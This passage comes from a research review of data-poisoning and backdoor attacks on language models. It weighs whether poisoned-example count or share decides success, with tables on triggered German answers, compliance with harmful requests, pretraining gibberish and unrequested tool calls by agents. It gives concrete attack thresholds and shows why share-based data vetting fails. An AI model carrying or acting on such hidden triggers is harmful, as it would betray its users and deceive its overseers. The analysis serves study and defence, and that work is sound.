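where n is the total number of examples. The term 0.86^N shrinks quickly as N grows, so the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. Solving the formula for an ASR of 50% gives the counts in the second column. The third column gives the counts one would expect if only the share mattered.

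| Total examples | Poisoned examples for 50% ASR, from the formula | If only the share mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 170 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 1,700 |

A hundredfold increase in the training set raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about a fifth. The exact counts are less reliable than this pattern. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data, or a different choice of mathematical operations, could have produced another formula.

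They obtained similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo. For its German backdoor, they drew on 125,000 English questions and answers and used a batch size of 1. The ASR passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. This range is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weaker for the largest set, which has 100,000 examples, because cost limited the researchers to a single run for most poison counts.

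GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. The difference could come from the model, the learning rate or the training method.

The Llama experiment gives better evidence about general examples than about contrast examples, because the number of contrast examples always equalled N and only the amount of general data varied independently. The German experiment partly fills this gap. Every clean example in it showed an English answer to a question without the trigger, and these examples did not weaken the backdoor either.

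Souly and colleagues examined in detail one Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. When the request contained a similar but wrong trigger, the model behaved normally 93% of the time. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the original model scored 76%, the poisoned model 69%, and a model fine-tuned without poison 58%. The poisoned model also lost less accuracy than the clean one on ARC-Easy.

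A side effect did appear on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful. The original model refused 6% of them, the model fine-tuned without poison refused 29%, and the poisoned model refused 39%. Fine-tuning itself accounts for most of the increase. Even so, testing the poisoned model for excessive caution would reveal a change that ordinary skill tests don't measure.

### The order of the data and the learning rate

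When Souly and colleagues shuffled the poisoned examples in with the rest, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. They also tried putting all the poisoned and contrast examples at the start or end of training, and then the amount of clean data mattered a great deal. When the poisoned examples came first, training on the general examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor, and the attack success rate was close to zero after 100,000 general examples.

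When the poisoned examples came last, 100 worked well but 20 did not. This is surprising, because 20 at the start were enough to create the backdoor before the clean training weakened it. The general examples seem to have made the model harder to poison. Consistent with this, a model that had first trained on 1,000 general examples needed fewer poisoned examples at the end than one that had trained on 10,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation.

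The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. On GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for an 80% attack success rate from 20 to 90. A hundredfold increase in dataset size had a much smaller effect. Many training programs lower the learning rate during training. Under such a schedule, poisoned examples placed at the end of training had little effect, but the schedule made little difference when they were shuffled throughout.

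### Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents

The same researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each model's training text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

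The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and considered an increase of 50 a noticeable deterioration. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

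The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of clean data, because model size and the amount of text grew together. Larger models often learn from fewer examples, which could have offset some of the effect of dilution. Only the extra runs on the two smaller models varied the amount of text alone, and they covered a fourfold range.

Gibberish is also an unusually simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't put these models through the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They approximated this training on Pythia-6.9B, an open model into which they had trained a German backdoor, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples that answered German questions in English. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero. On GPT-3.5-turbo, up to 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%. But these examples corrected the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, and a developer who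 didn't know about the backdoor could hardly do that on purpose.

The Pythia experiments also suggest that the required number of poisoned examples is not constant. The researchers resumed pretraining from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR again followed the number of poisoned examples seen, whatever the share, but the model needed more of them in total when each batch contained more. The researchers suggest that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and that putting many poisoned examples into one step wastes some of them. If so, the example count is partly a proxy for the number of these steps, and a close one only when few batches contain more than one poisoned example.

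### Evidence that dilution can work

In an older experiment on image models, a fixed number of poisoned examples did not always work equally well as the dataset grew. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained models similar to OpenAI's CLIP, which learn to match images with captions. They varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million images and trained eight models for each setting. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong at every dataset size. With 75, its strength held steady up to one million images but fell at two and three million.

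This result could reflect either a minimum share of poisoned images or, as it is often read, a minimum count above which clean data no longer matters. The 75 images were still effective at 0.0075% of the dataset but had weakened at 0.00375%. The 300 images would reach those shares only in datasets of 4 million and 8 million examples, which Carlini and Terzis didn't test, so they may not have diluted the 300 images enough to weaken the backdoor.

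Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, offer apparently stronger evidence for dilution. They studied a behaviour that has no trigger. Their poisoned examples contain only harmless content, but training on them makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In one experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they kept the total at 1,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. In another, they kept all 1,000 poisoned examples and added up to 2,000 ordinary ones, either dialogue summaries or mathematics problems.

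The ASR in the table is the share of harmful test requests that the model answered without using a standard refusal phrase. A language model also rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the summaries and the second is for the mathematics problems.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Poison share | ASR | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
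| 100 | 900 | 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 300 | 700 | 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 700 | 300 | 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 900 | 100 | 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 94% | 2.47 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 67% | 79%, 86% | 1.76, 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 86%, 81% | 1.86, 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 96%, 56% | 1.90, 1.53 |

The number of poisoned examples seems to matter even when their share is fixed. At a 50% share, the ASR was 15% with 500 poisoned examples and more than 80% with 1,000. In the first six rows, the behaviour hardly appeared until poisoned examples made up most of the set, but their number changed along with their share, so those rows can't separate the two effects.

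The experiments also differed in the type of ordinary data they used, which confounds the comparison. In the fixed-total experiment, this data came from Alpaca, which the researchers had also used to make the poisoned examples, and it may have counteracted them more effectively than summaries or mathematics did. Dilution had some effect even at a fixed count, since every mixture scored lower on harmfulness than the undiluted set, but the low ASR at small shares can't be attributed to dilution alone.

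Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment by Keshavs (2026) that has the same problem. Keshavs used subliminal data to give Qwen3.5-9B a political bias that depended on a trigger, and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of a fixed set of 20,000 examples. The effect did not grow in proportion to the share. But because the dataset size was fixed, the number of poisoned examples rose with the share, from 100 to 4,000, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

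Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, studied preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. In some of their attacks, poisoned pairs taught the model to mention a particular company or politician when the trigger was present. They varied the poison share from 0.01% to 5% of one dataset and fitted the formula

log f = a × p + b

to the frequency f of these mentions. Here a and b are constants that differ between models and targets. The six fitted values of a range from 58 to 183. With natural logarithms, each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the frequency by somewhere between 1.8 and 6.2.

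Such growth can't continue for long, because a frequency can't exceed 100%. Three of the six fitted lines already predict more than that at a share of 5%, so in those cases the formula can describe only the start of the curve. The formula would fit just as well with the count in place of the share, because poisoned pairs replaced clean ones in a dataset of fixed size.

### Thresholds across studies

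The table lists the amounts of poison that had a clear effect in each experiment. Shares are measured in examples, except for the pretrained models, where they are in tokens.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Poison count | Poison share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | German answers | 50–90 | 0.05%–9% | ASR above 80% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Compliance with harmful requests | 100 | 10% | ASR of 96% |
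| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | 0.00016%–0.0035% | Clear effect, none with 100 |
| Carlini and Terzis, image model | Wrong label for any image with the trigger | 300 | 0.01% | ASR of about 50% |
| Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | German answers learned from number lists | About 500 | 0.5% | Learning begins |
| *Safety Offset Learning*, Llama-3.2-3B | Compliance with harmful requests, no trigger | 900 | 90% | ASR of 72% |

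Other published counts range from 10 examples in *PoisonForge*, a study of behaviours tied to a topic or task, to about 750 in Pallakonda and colleagues' work on tool-calling agents. The counts in the table vary by a factor of less than 20, while the shares vary by a factor of more than 500,000. This suggests that the count is the better guide to what a model learns, although the largest part of the spread in shares comes from comparing pretraining with fine-tuning.

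No row gives a threshold that can be applied elsewhere. "Learned" means an ASR above 80% in one row and the first sign of the behaviour in another. Some thresholds are also imprecise because researchers tested widely spaced counts. In the pretraining experiment, researchers tested 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between, so the true threshold lies somewhere in that range.

The goal of the attack also matters. When Carlini and Terzis tried to make a model mislabel one specific image, with no trigger, three poisoned examples among 3 million were enough in 40% of attempts. They used 100 times as many to affect any image that carried the trigger.

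Even with the same behaviour and dataset, attack success varies widely between models. At a poison share of 3%, *PoisonBench* reports an average attack success of less than 1% for Yi-1.5-9B and 82% for Qwen-1.5-14B. Attack success is the increase in mentions of the target name over a model trained on clean data. Size doesn't explain the difference, because larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less so in others. The target name also mattered. For Llama-2-7B, success was 4% with one name and 96% with another. Changing only the trigger raised success on Llama-3-8B from 5% to 97%.

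Batch size may set another limit in some cases. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data eventually weakened their backdoor, once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. This can't be a general rule, because GPT-3.5-turbo still learned the backdoor when Souly and colleagues trained it on one example at a time, with more than a thousand clean steps between poisoned examples at 100,000 examples. Subliminal examples carry a much fainter signal than German answers, which may be why they depend more on regular repetition.

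A limit on the share of poisoned examples is therefore a poor safeguard for people who vet training data. A limit of 0.1% allows one poisoned example in a set of 1,000, too few to teach any backdoor in the table. In a set of 100,000 it allows 100, more than GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn the German backdoor.

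## Why ordinary examples often fail to wash out a triggered behaviour

Adding clean data reduces the weight of the poisoned examples in the average loss, but in most of the experiments so far it barely weakened the backdoor. We can explain much of this by working out which behaviour minimises the loss and by counting the training steps that include a poisoned example. Both calculations simplify real training, and what they leave out helps to explain the cases in which clean data does weaken the backdoor.

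### Where the loss is lowest

Let s be the probability that a model with the German backdoor answers in German when a question contains the code word. If the code word occurs only in poisoned examples, s affects only one part of the average loss:

triggered part = −p × log s.

The slope of this expression is −p/s, which is negative for every s between 0 and 1, so the loss falls until s reaches 1. A smaller share p makes the slope shallower, but the loss is still lowest at s = 1 for any share above zero, whether 10% or 0.001%. The English answers to questions without the code word affect a separate probability, which the model can keep near zero at the same time.

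The result is different if the model can't tell poisoned prompts from clean ones. As with the untriggered German answers discussed earlier, the best probability is then the share of those prompts that have German answers. For n poisoned examples with German answers and m clean examples with English answers, this is

s = n / (n + m).

With 50 poisoned and 450 clean examples, the best probability is 10%. Another 500 clean examples of the same kind would halve it to 5%.

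Many real cases lie between these two. Suppose the code word is an ordinary word that also occurs in one in every thousand clean questions, all with English answers. With 50 poisoned examples and no other clue to the answer's language, the best probability to assign to each language depends on the size of the training set.

| Total examples | Clean examples with the word | Best probability of a German answer |
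|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5% |

Dilution works here because more clean examples contradict the poisoned ones as the dataset grows. General examples without the word increase the clean count B but not m. A model that recognises the trigger only roughly is another intermediate case, since it treats some clean prompts as if they contained the trigger.

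Fine-tuning also tends to keep a model close to its starting point, which has a similar effect to clean examples that contradict the poison. Clarke and colleagues describe this with ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients. With plenty of closely matched clean data, the fraction of the targeted behaviour that appears with the trigger approaches

N / (N + c),

where c depends on the strength of the penalty. This is the same formula as before, with the penalty acting like c clean examples that contain the trigger. At c = 1,500, a value they chose for illustration, 500 poisoned examples give a limit of 25% and 5,000 give 77%. The count matters in this model because c stays fixed as the dataset grows. If c grew in proportion to the dataset, as it would with a fixed penalty on the average loss, the share would matter instead.

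Training also may not reach the lowest point of the loss. For the tool-calling agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained, the ASR at that point would be 100% even with 25 poisoned examples. But no run with fewer than 750 reached 90%, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half of the training set. Success became common only from about 1,000.

### How many training steps include poison

Training usually updates the weights after each batch of examples. With batches of 32 and one pass through a shuffled dataset, the expected number of batches with at least one poisoned example is about

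(total examples / 32) × (1 − (1 − p)^32).

The table applies this formula to 250 poisoned examples. The last column shows what happens if training always stops after 313 batches and draws examples at random in proportion to their share.

| Total examples | Poison share | Batches in one pass | Batches with poison in one pass | Batches with poison out of 313 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 32 | 32 | 313 |
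| 10,000 | 2.5% | 313 | 174 | 174 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 3,125 | 241 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 31,250 | 249 | 2 or 3 |

With 250 poisoned examples and a batch size of 32, increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of updates that include a poisoned example from 174 to 241 in one full pass, because fewer poisoned examples share a batch. This number can never exceed 250. The total weight of the poison stays the same. Each poisoned example contributes 1/32 of one batch, so together they contribute about eight batches' worth of training at every dataset size. In the larger dataset, the poison has a tenth of the weight in an average step, but a full pass takes ten times as many steps.

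This cancellation disappears when the number of training steps is fixed. In the last column, cutting the share tenfold also cuts the number of poisoned examples the model sees tenfold. Dilution therefore does protect someone who enlarges a dataset without training for longer, but much of the new data goes unused.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports how many poisoned examples a model needs to learn a backdoor in 200 steps of LoRA training, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the backdoor reliably from 23 poisoned examples, or 4.2% of the training set, while a version with 7 billion parameters needed 15 or fewer. With more clean data and the same 200 steps, each model would have trained on its poisoned examples less often, so these thresholds may not hold for larger datasets.

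Repeated passes also make published counts hard to compare. Pallakonda and colleagues trained for two passes, so their 750 examples gave 1,500 exposures. Clarke and colleagues usually trained for ten, and their Qwen model began to learn at roughly 500 examples, or 5,000 exposures. More passes don't always strengthen the behaviour. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, the German behaviour appeared but in most runs fell back to 0% in later passes, although the poisoned examples were still in the data.

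### What clean updates do to the backdoor

Counting poisoned updates says nothing about the clean updates between them. To a first approximation, one small clean update changes the loss on the targeted behaviour by

−η × (∇L_general · ∇L_targeted),

where η is the learning rate and the product in brackets measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and the clean update leaves the backdoor alone. If they point in opposite directions, the clean update weakens it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified right-angled gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks.

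A related geometric fact makes this plausible for a trigger unrelated to the normal task. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) note in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that two random directions in a space with d dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, with an overlap of about 1/√d, or about 1% in 10,000 dimensions. Their argument concerns the directions of inputs to a simple classifier, so it is only suggestive for the gradients of a language model.

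Even a small amount of interference could add up over thousands of clean updates. Suppose that each poisoned update adds an amount g to the strength of the backdoor, and that every step removes a small fraction δ of it. If a fraction f of the batches contain poison, the strength after T steps is about

(f × g / δ) × (1 − e^(−δT)).

When δT is much smaller than 1, this is close to g × f × T, which is g times the number of poisoned updates, so the count decides the outcome of a short run. When δT is much larger than 1, it levels off at f × g / δ, so the outcome of a very long run depends on the share of poison. With δ = 0.001, for example, the 250 poisoned examples would have the strength of 149 updates in the set of 10,000, 74 in the set of 100,000 and only 8 in the set of a million.

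Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor is consistent with this explanation, since additional clean data weakened it once poisoned examples became rarer than one per batch. Souly and colleagues' results fit less well. When they put all the poisoned examples first, about 3,000 clean updates nearly erased the backdoor. If the model forgets that quickly, diluting shuffled poisoned examples to the same extent should also have weakened the backdoor substantially, but it made little difference.

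A behaviour that a model relearns at intervals may be harder to erase than one it learns all at once. Souly and colleagues found some evidence that persistence depends on how the poisoned examples are spread through training. They trained Pythia on three different poisoned mixtures until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then continued training on clean data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, which a single forgetting rate can't explain. They consider three mixtures too few to support any rule.

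A falling learning rate made little difference when the data was shuffled, probably because the model still trains on many of the scattered poisoned examples at a rate close to the peak. If the rate falls steadily to zero, the average rate for these examples is half the peak, whether the run has 300 steps or 30,000. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, can matter a great deal. Clarke and colleagues' Gemma model learned the German backdoor with AdamW, which adjusts the size of each weight's steps to its recent gradients. The model never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent, even though the simple calculation of total weight fits that method better.

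### Poisoned updates or poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues proposed that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. This was their explanation for why Pythia needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%). If they are right, this could also help explain the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed, since dilution hardly changes the number of poisoned updates in a full pass. By "sequential" they can't mean consecutive, because with 250 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000, only one batch in every 13 is poisoned, and the gaps in their GPT-3.5-turbo runs were much longer.

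The Llama fine-tuning results allow a rough check of whether the number of poisoned examples or the number of updates containing them matters more. The fitted formula gives an ASR of 50% at 17, 19 and 20 poisoned examples in sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. With batches of 32, those examples fall in about 13, 18 and 20 updates. If only the number of updates mattered, the largest set should have needed about 13 poisoned examples, because almost every one would be in a separate batch. The number of examples varies less across the three sets than the number of updates, although the differences are small and the formula is only approximate.

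The Pythia and Llama results are compatible if a second poisoned example in a batch still helps the model learn the backdoor, but a fiftieth adds very little. Poisoned batches in the Llama runs rarely contained more than two poisoned examples at these counts. The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments can't separate the effect of poisoned examples from that of poisoned updates, because with a batch size of 1 every poisoned example is also a poisoned update.

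Near the threshold, neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples fully determines the outcome. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mixture, changing only the random seed, and the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, so they could not be used to tell which models had learned the backdoor. A threshold count is therefore better understood as a range in which the attack becomes likely to succeed, and a single failed run below it is little evidence of safety.

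### A critical share in data mixing

Some kinds of learning do seem to require a minimum share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on a mix of web text and invented biographies, each of which gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They then tested whether the models could complete sentences about these facts.

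A model with 70 million parameters trained on 320,000 biographies learned almost none of them when they made up 25% or less of the mixture. Its accuracy rose steadily once their share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, had an accuracy of nearly zero at a 30% share and 80% at a 40% share. Longer training didn't remove the threshold. At a 20% share, the smaller model had still learned almost none of the biographies after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

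Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model that can store only so much information lowers its total loss most by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity. A rare fact is worth storing only if it comes up often enough to be worth more than additional knowledge of web text. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning is proportional to

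1 / M^(1+α).

The loss on web text gave an estimate of 0.283 for α, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but the exponent measured directly from biographies was 1.152. At that value, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times as rare.

The researchers also discarded some biographies but kept the overall share of biography text the same, so each remaining biography appeared more often. Keeping half of the 1.28 million biographies raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on the full set from near zero to 37%. How often each fact appeared therefore mattered more than the amount of biographical text.

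At first sight, a critical frequency contradicts a near-constant poison count. If a dataset grows and the model stays the same, the frequency of a fixed number of poisoned examples must eventually fall below any threshold. In Souly and colleagues' main pretraining experiment, however, the amount of text grew in proportion to the model. The frequency of a fixed number of poisoned documents then falls as 1/M, while the threshold falls slightly faster, as 1/M^(1+α). The number of documents needed would therefore be proportional to

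M × 1/M^(1+α) = M^(−α).

This number would fall by 37% with the measured exponent, and by 58% with the predicted one, as models grow from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so they could easily have missed a decrease of this size. If the biography results carry over to backdoors, a near-constant count in pretraining is therefore compatible with a critical share that shrinks as models grow.

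This argument doesn't cover the fine-tuning experiments, where the model stayed the same while the dataset grew a hundredfold. A difference in capacity probably explains why no critical share appeared there. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, which a small model had to store alongside its knowledge of web text. A German backdoor adds one rule to a large model that already knows German, so it doesn't have to displace anything else. Gu and colleagues also assume that a model has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity, and a brief fine-tuning run is far from that.

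However, a critical share can exist for a single skill as well as for a large collection of facts. The same researchers mixed web text with examples of calculating the slope between two points, and found a similar threshold in a model with 70 million parameters. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) finds a related effect in a mixture of 32 simple regression tasks, some much rarer than others. Wider models retained more of the rare tasks, partly because updates for different tasks interfered less with one another. Dilution might therefore protect a small model whose capacity is already in heavy use, even if it does little for a large one. Testing this would require training such a model on a fixed number of poisoned examples and increasing amounts of clean data, for long enough to fill its capacity.

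### Theories of the poisoning threshold

Several mathematical models predict how much poison an attack needs, but most use the share of poisoned examples and not the count. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a small classifier that sorts noisy points into two classes. A poisoned point carries a trigger of adjustable strength and the wrong label. As the poisoned fraction π of one class falls, the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate grows as π^(−1/2) if the classifier is linear, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can learn a feature that detects the trigger. Cutting π to a hundredth of its value therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong for the linear classifier and about three times as strong for the other.

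An attack that poisoned 1% of one class in data modelled on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, succeeded 97% of the time against the classifier that learned a feature and 15% of the time against the linear one. Because of the noise, this model falls between the two limiting cases of the loss calculation. The share of poisoned examples matters when the trigger is weak, because poisoned and clean points then overlap, whereas a strong trigger separates them.

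Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the near-constant count, but it explains only how learning new features can make a model much less sensitive to dilution than a linear analysis would suggest. Their calculation assumes unlimited data, so the number of poisoned examples doesn't appear in it. It also requires a stronger trigger as the poisoned share falls, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same.

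Flynn and colleagues likewise fix the poisoned share, but let the number of examples and the number of input dimensions grow together. In their model, strengthening the trigger during training makes the attack more successful up to a point, then less successful. Seddik and Seddik strengthen the trigger in both training and testing, while Flynn and colleagues keep the test trigger fixed, so the two results don't conflict. Either result is hard to apply to text, because a code word has no obvious strength that an experimenter can gradually increase.

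*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks* proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and in a common type of neural network. No minimum above one therefore holds for every model. The proofs don't imply that one example would backdoor a chat model, because they let the attacker make the example's numerical values large enough to steer training, which isn't possible with an ordinary instruction and answer.

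The share matters more for general damage than for a specific triggered behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The increase in perplexity approximately followed

increase = C × p^a,

where C and a change with model size and the length of training. They prove that a would normally be 2 if the loss varied smoothly with the share around the best clean model, so halving the share would reduce the damage to a quarter. Their language models gave values of a that weren't whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but influential examples and to training that stops before it has fully settled.

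This dependence on share is compatible with backdoors needing a nearly constant number of poisoned examples. When corrupted text has no distinctive trigger, the model can't tell its contexts from those of clean text, so adding clean data reduces the corrupted text's influence, as in the n/(n + m) calculation. A rare trigger separates the poisoned contexts from the clean ones, so the same clean data does much less to counteract the poisoned examples.

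## What keeps the behaviour tied to its trigger

A model can learn to answer in German without learning to do so only when the code word appears. The poisoned examples pair German answers with the code word, but they don't show what to do when the code word is absent. The model has to learn that from clean examples or already know it from earlier training. The medical model in *Semantic Containment* behaved well without its trigger after training on no clean data, so earlier training is sometimes enough. Often it isn't, and the model may then answer in German even without the code word.

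Only the clean examples directly discourage the model from answering in German when the code word is absent, and each mainly affects prompts similar to its own. General examples cover unrelated requests, while contrast examples cover prompts close to the poisoned ones, where the model is most likely to answer in German without the code word.

### The sweep of 161 training runs

Pallakonda and colleagues measured both kinds of learning in tool-using agents. The targeted behaviour was an extra tool call that the user didn't request. They trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B 161 times, with N from 25 to 3,181 and B from 795 to 3,181. In the range where results changed from failure to success, they trained four models on each mixture with different random seeds. They counted the backdoor as learned if the ASR was at least 90%.

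By that standard, 63 runs succeeded, all with at least 750 poisoned examples. The pattern is less regular when the runs are grouped by poison share.

| Poison share | Runs | Backdoor learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 |

Pallakonda and colleagues cite the dip in success in the 35–45% group as a sign that the share of poisoned examples doesn't decide the outcome. This is weak evidence, because that group has only 17 runs, so the fall from 46% to 35% of runs succeeding could easily be chance. Apart from the dip, success rises with the share, but it would also do so if the number of poisoned examples were the real cause, since number and share tend to rise together. The failure of mixtures with a high share but few poisoned examples is stronger evidence that the share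 doesn't decide the outcome.

The four models mentioned earlier that differed only in their random seed had 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples.

| Final training loss | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.2743 | 99.7% |
| 0.2763 | 88.6% |
| 0.2767 | 99.6% |
| 0.2809 | 23.1% |

The run with the weakest backdoor had the highest loss, but it was only 0.004 above the next run, and someone who had trained a single model would have nothing to compare it with. The run at 88.6% counts as a failure, although its backdoor would work most of the time. Pallakonda and colleagues give no success probability for individual mixtures because two successes in four runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

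### False triggers and the clean count

Among the 63 models that had learned the backdoor, Pallakonda and colleagues called a model conditional if its false-trigger rate was at most 2%. Most models trained on few clean examples were far above that limit.

| Clean count B | Models with the backdoor | Of these, conditional | Median false-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
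| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With 795 clean examples, the typical model made the extra call on almost every request, so the behaviour was not tied to the trigger as it would be in a backdoored agent. Pallakonda and colleagues describe the pattern as a rule about the balance between the two kinds of data. 31 of 36 models were conditional when N was no larger than B, compared with only 7 of 27 when N was larger.

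The counts don't establish that the balance itself is responsible. All 23 models in the bottom row fall on the favourable side of the rule because N never exceeded 3,181 in the sweep. Without them, the comparison is 8 of 13 against 7 of 27, which still supports the rule but much less strongly (p ≈ 0.04 by Fisher's exact test, compared with p < 0.00001 for the full set).

The clean count alone sorts the models better. With 1,988 or more clean examples, 34 of 35 models were conditional, and with 1,591 or fewer, only 4 of 28 were. So at least three of the seven models that stayed conditional despite N > B had trained on 1,988 or 2,386 clean examples. A model may therefore need a certain number of clean examples to learn when not to show the behaviour, much as it needs a certain number of poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. However, a cut-off chosen after seeing the results is likely to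 fit them well, so this one needs to be tested on new results.

Training length is another possible explanation. Every run made two passes over its data in batches of 32, so the number of updates grew with B. With 2,000 poisoned examples, a run made about 175 updates at the smallest clean count and 324 at the largest. Training may have ended before some models with few clean examples learned to use the trigger. Training them for as many updates as the larger mixtures would test this, but the sweep didn't include such runs.

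Pallakonda and colleagues tested the models with greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable output. This probably also makes the line at N = B look sharper than it is. A model that ignores the trigger might make the extra call with probability N / (N + B). If N is larger than B, this probability exceeds 50%, so under greedy decoding the model makes the call on every prompt. Its ASR is 100%, and it counts as having learned an unconditional backdoor. If N is smaller than B, such a model never makes the call and counts as having learned nothing. The comparison of 31 in 36 with 7 in 27 leaves out the models that never make the call.

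This also limits what can be concluded from the floor of 750 poisoned examples. The smallest clean set had 795 examples, so every run below the floor had more clean examples than poisoned ones. The sweep can't show whether a few hundred poisoned examples would produce the behaviour, with or without its trigger, if they outnumbered the clean ones.

The models in the bottom row of the table had still clearly learned to use the trigger, since they made the extra call on at least 90% of triggered conversations and at most 2% of untriggered ones. The contrast examples had already prevented nearly all false triggers before Pallakonda and colleagues tried a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded models for omitting the extra call when the trigger was absent. On the full dataset, this stage lowered the false-trigger rate from 0.3% to between 0% and 0.2% for the 4B model, and from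 0.6% to 0.3% for an 8B model.

How far the numbers carry over to other mixtures is uncertain. The sweep covers one size of model and one behaviour. Its clean data are all contrast examples, with no Alpaca-style filler, so it can't show whether 2,000 general examples would confine the behaviour as well as 2,000 contrast examples did. General examples probably wouldn't confine it as well on untriggered tool-use requests, judging by the GPT-4o models that behaved well in ordinary conversation but badly when a prompt looked like code. Souly and colleagues' work on harmful requests used matched contrast examples, and it provides little evidence about what happens when such examples are scarce.

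### Skills after training on the full dataset

Pallakonda and colleagues tested 4B and 8B models on 18 benchmarks after training them on all 3,181 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples. They also trained a control model of each size on only the clean examples. The table gives the average and some of the individual scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | 4B original | 4B clean | 4B poisoned | 8B original | 8B clean | 8B poisoned |
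|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 94.4 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.7 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 73.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.6 | 67.3 | 56.6 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.3 | 11.1 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
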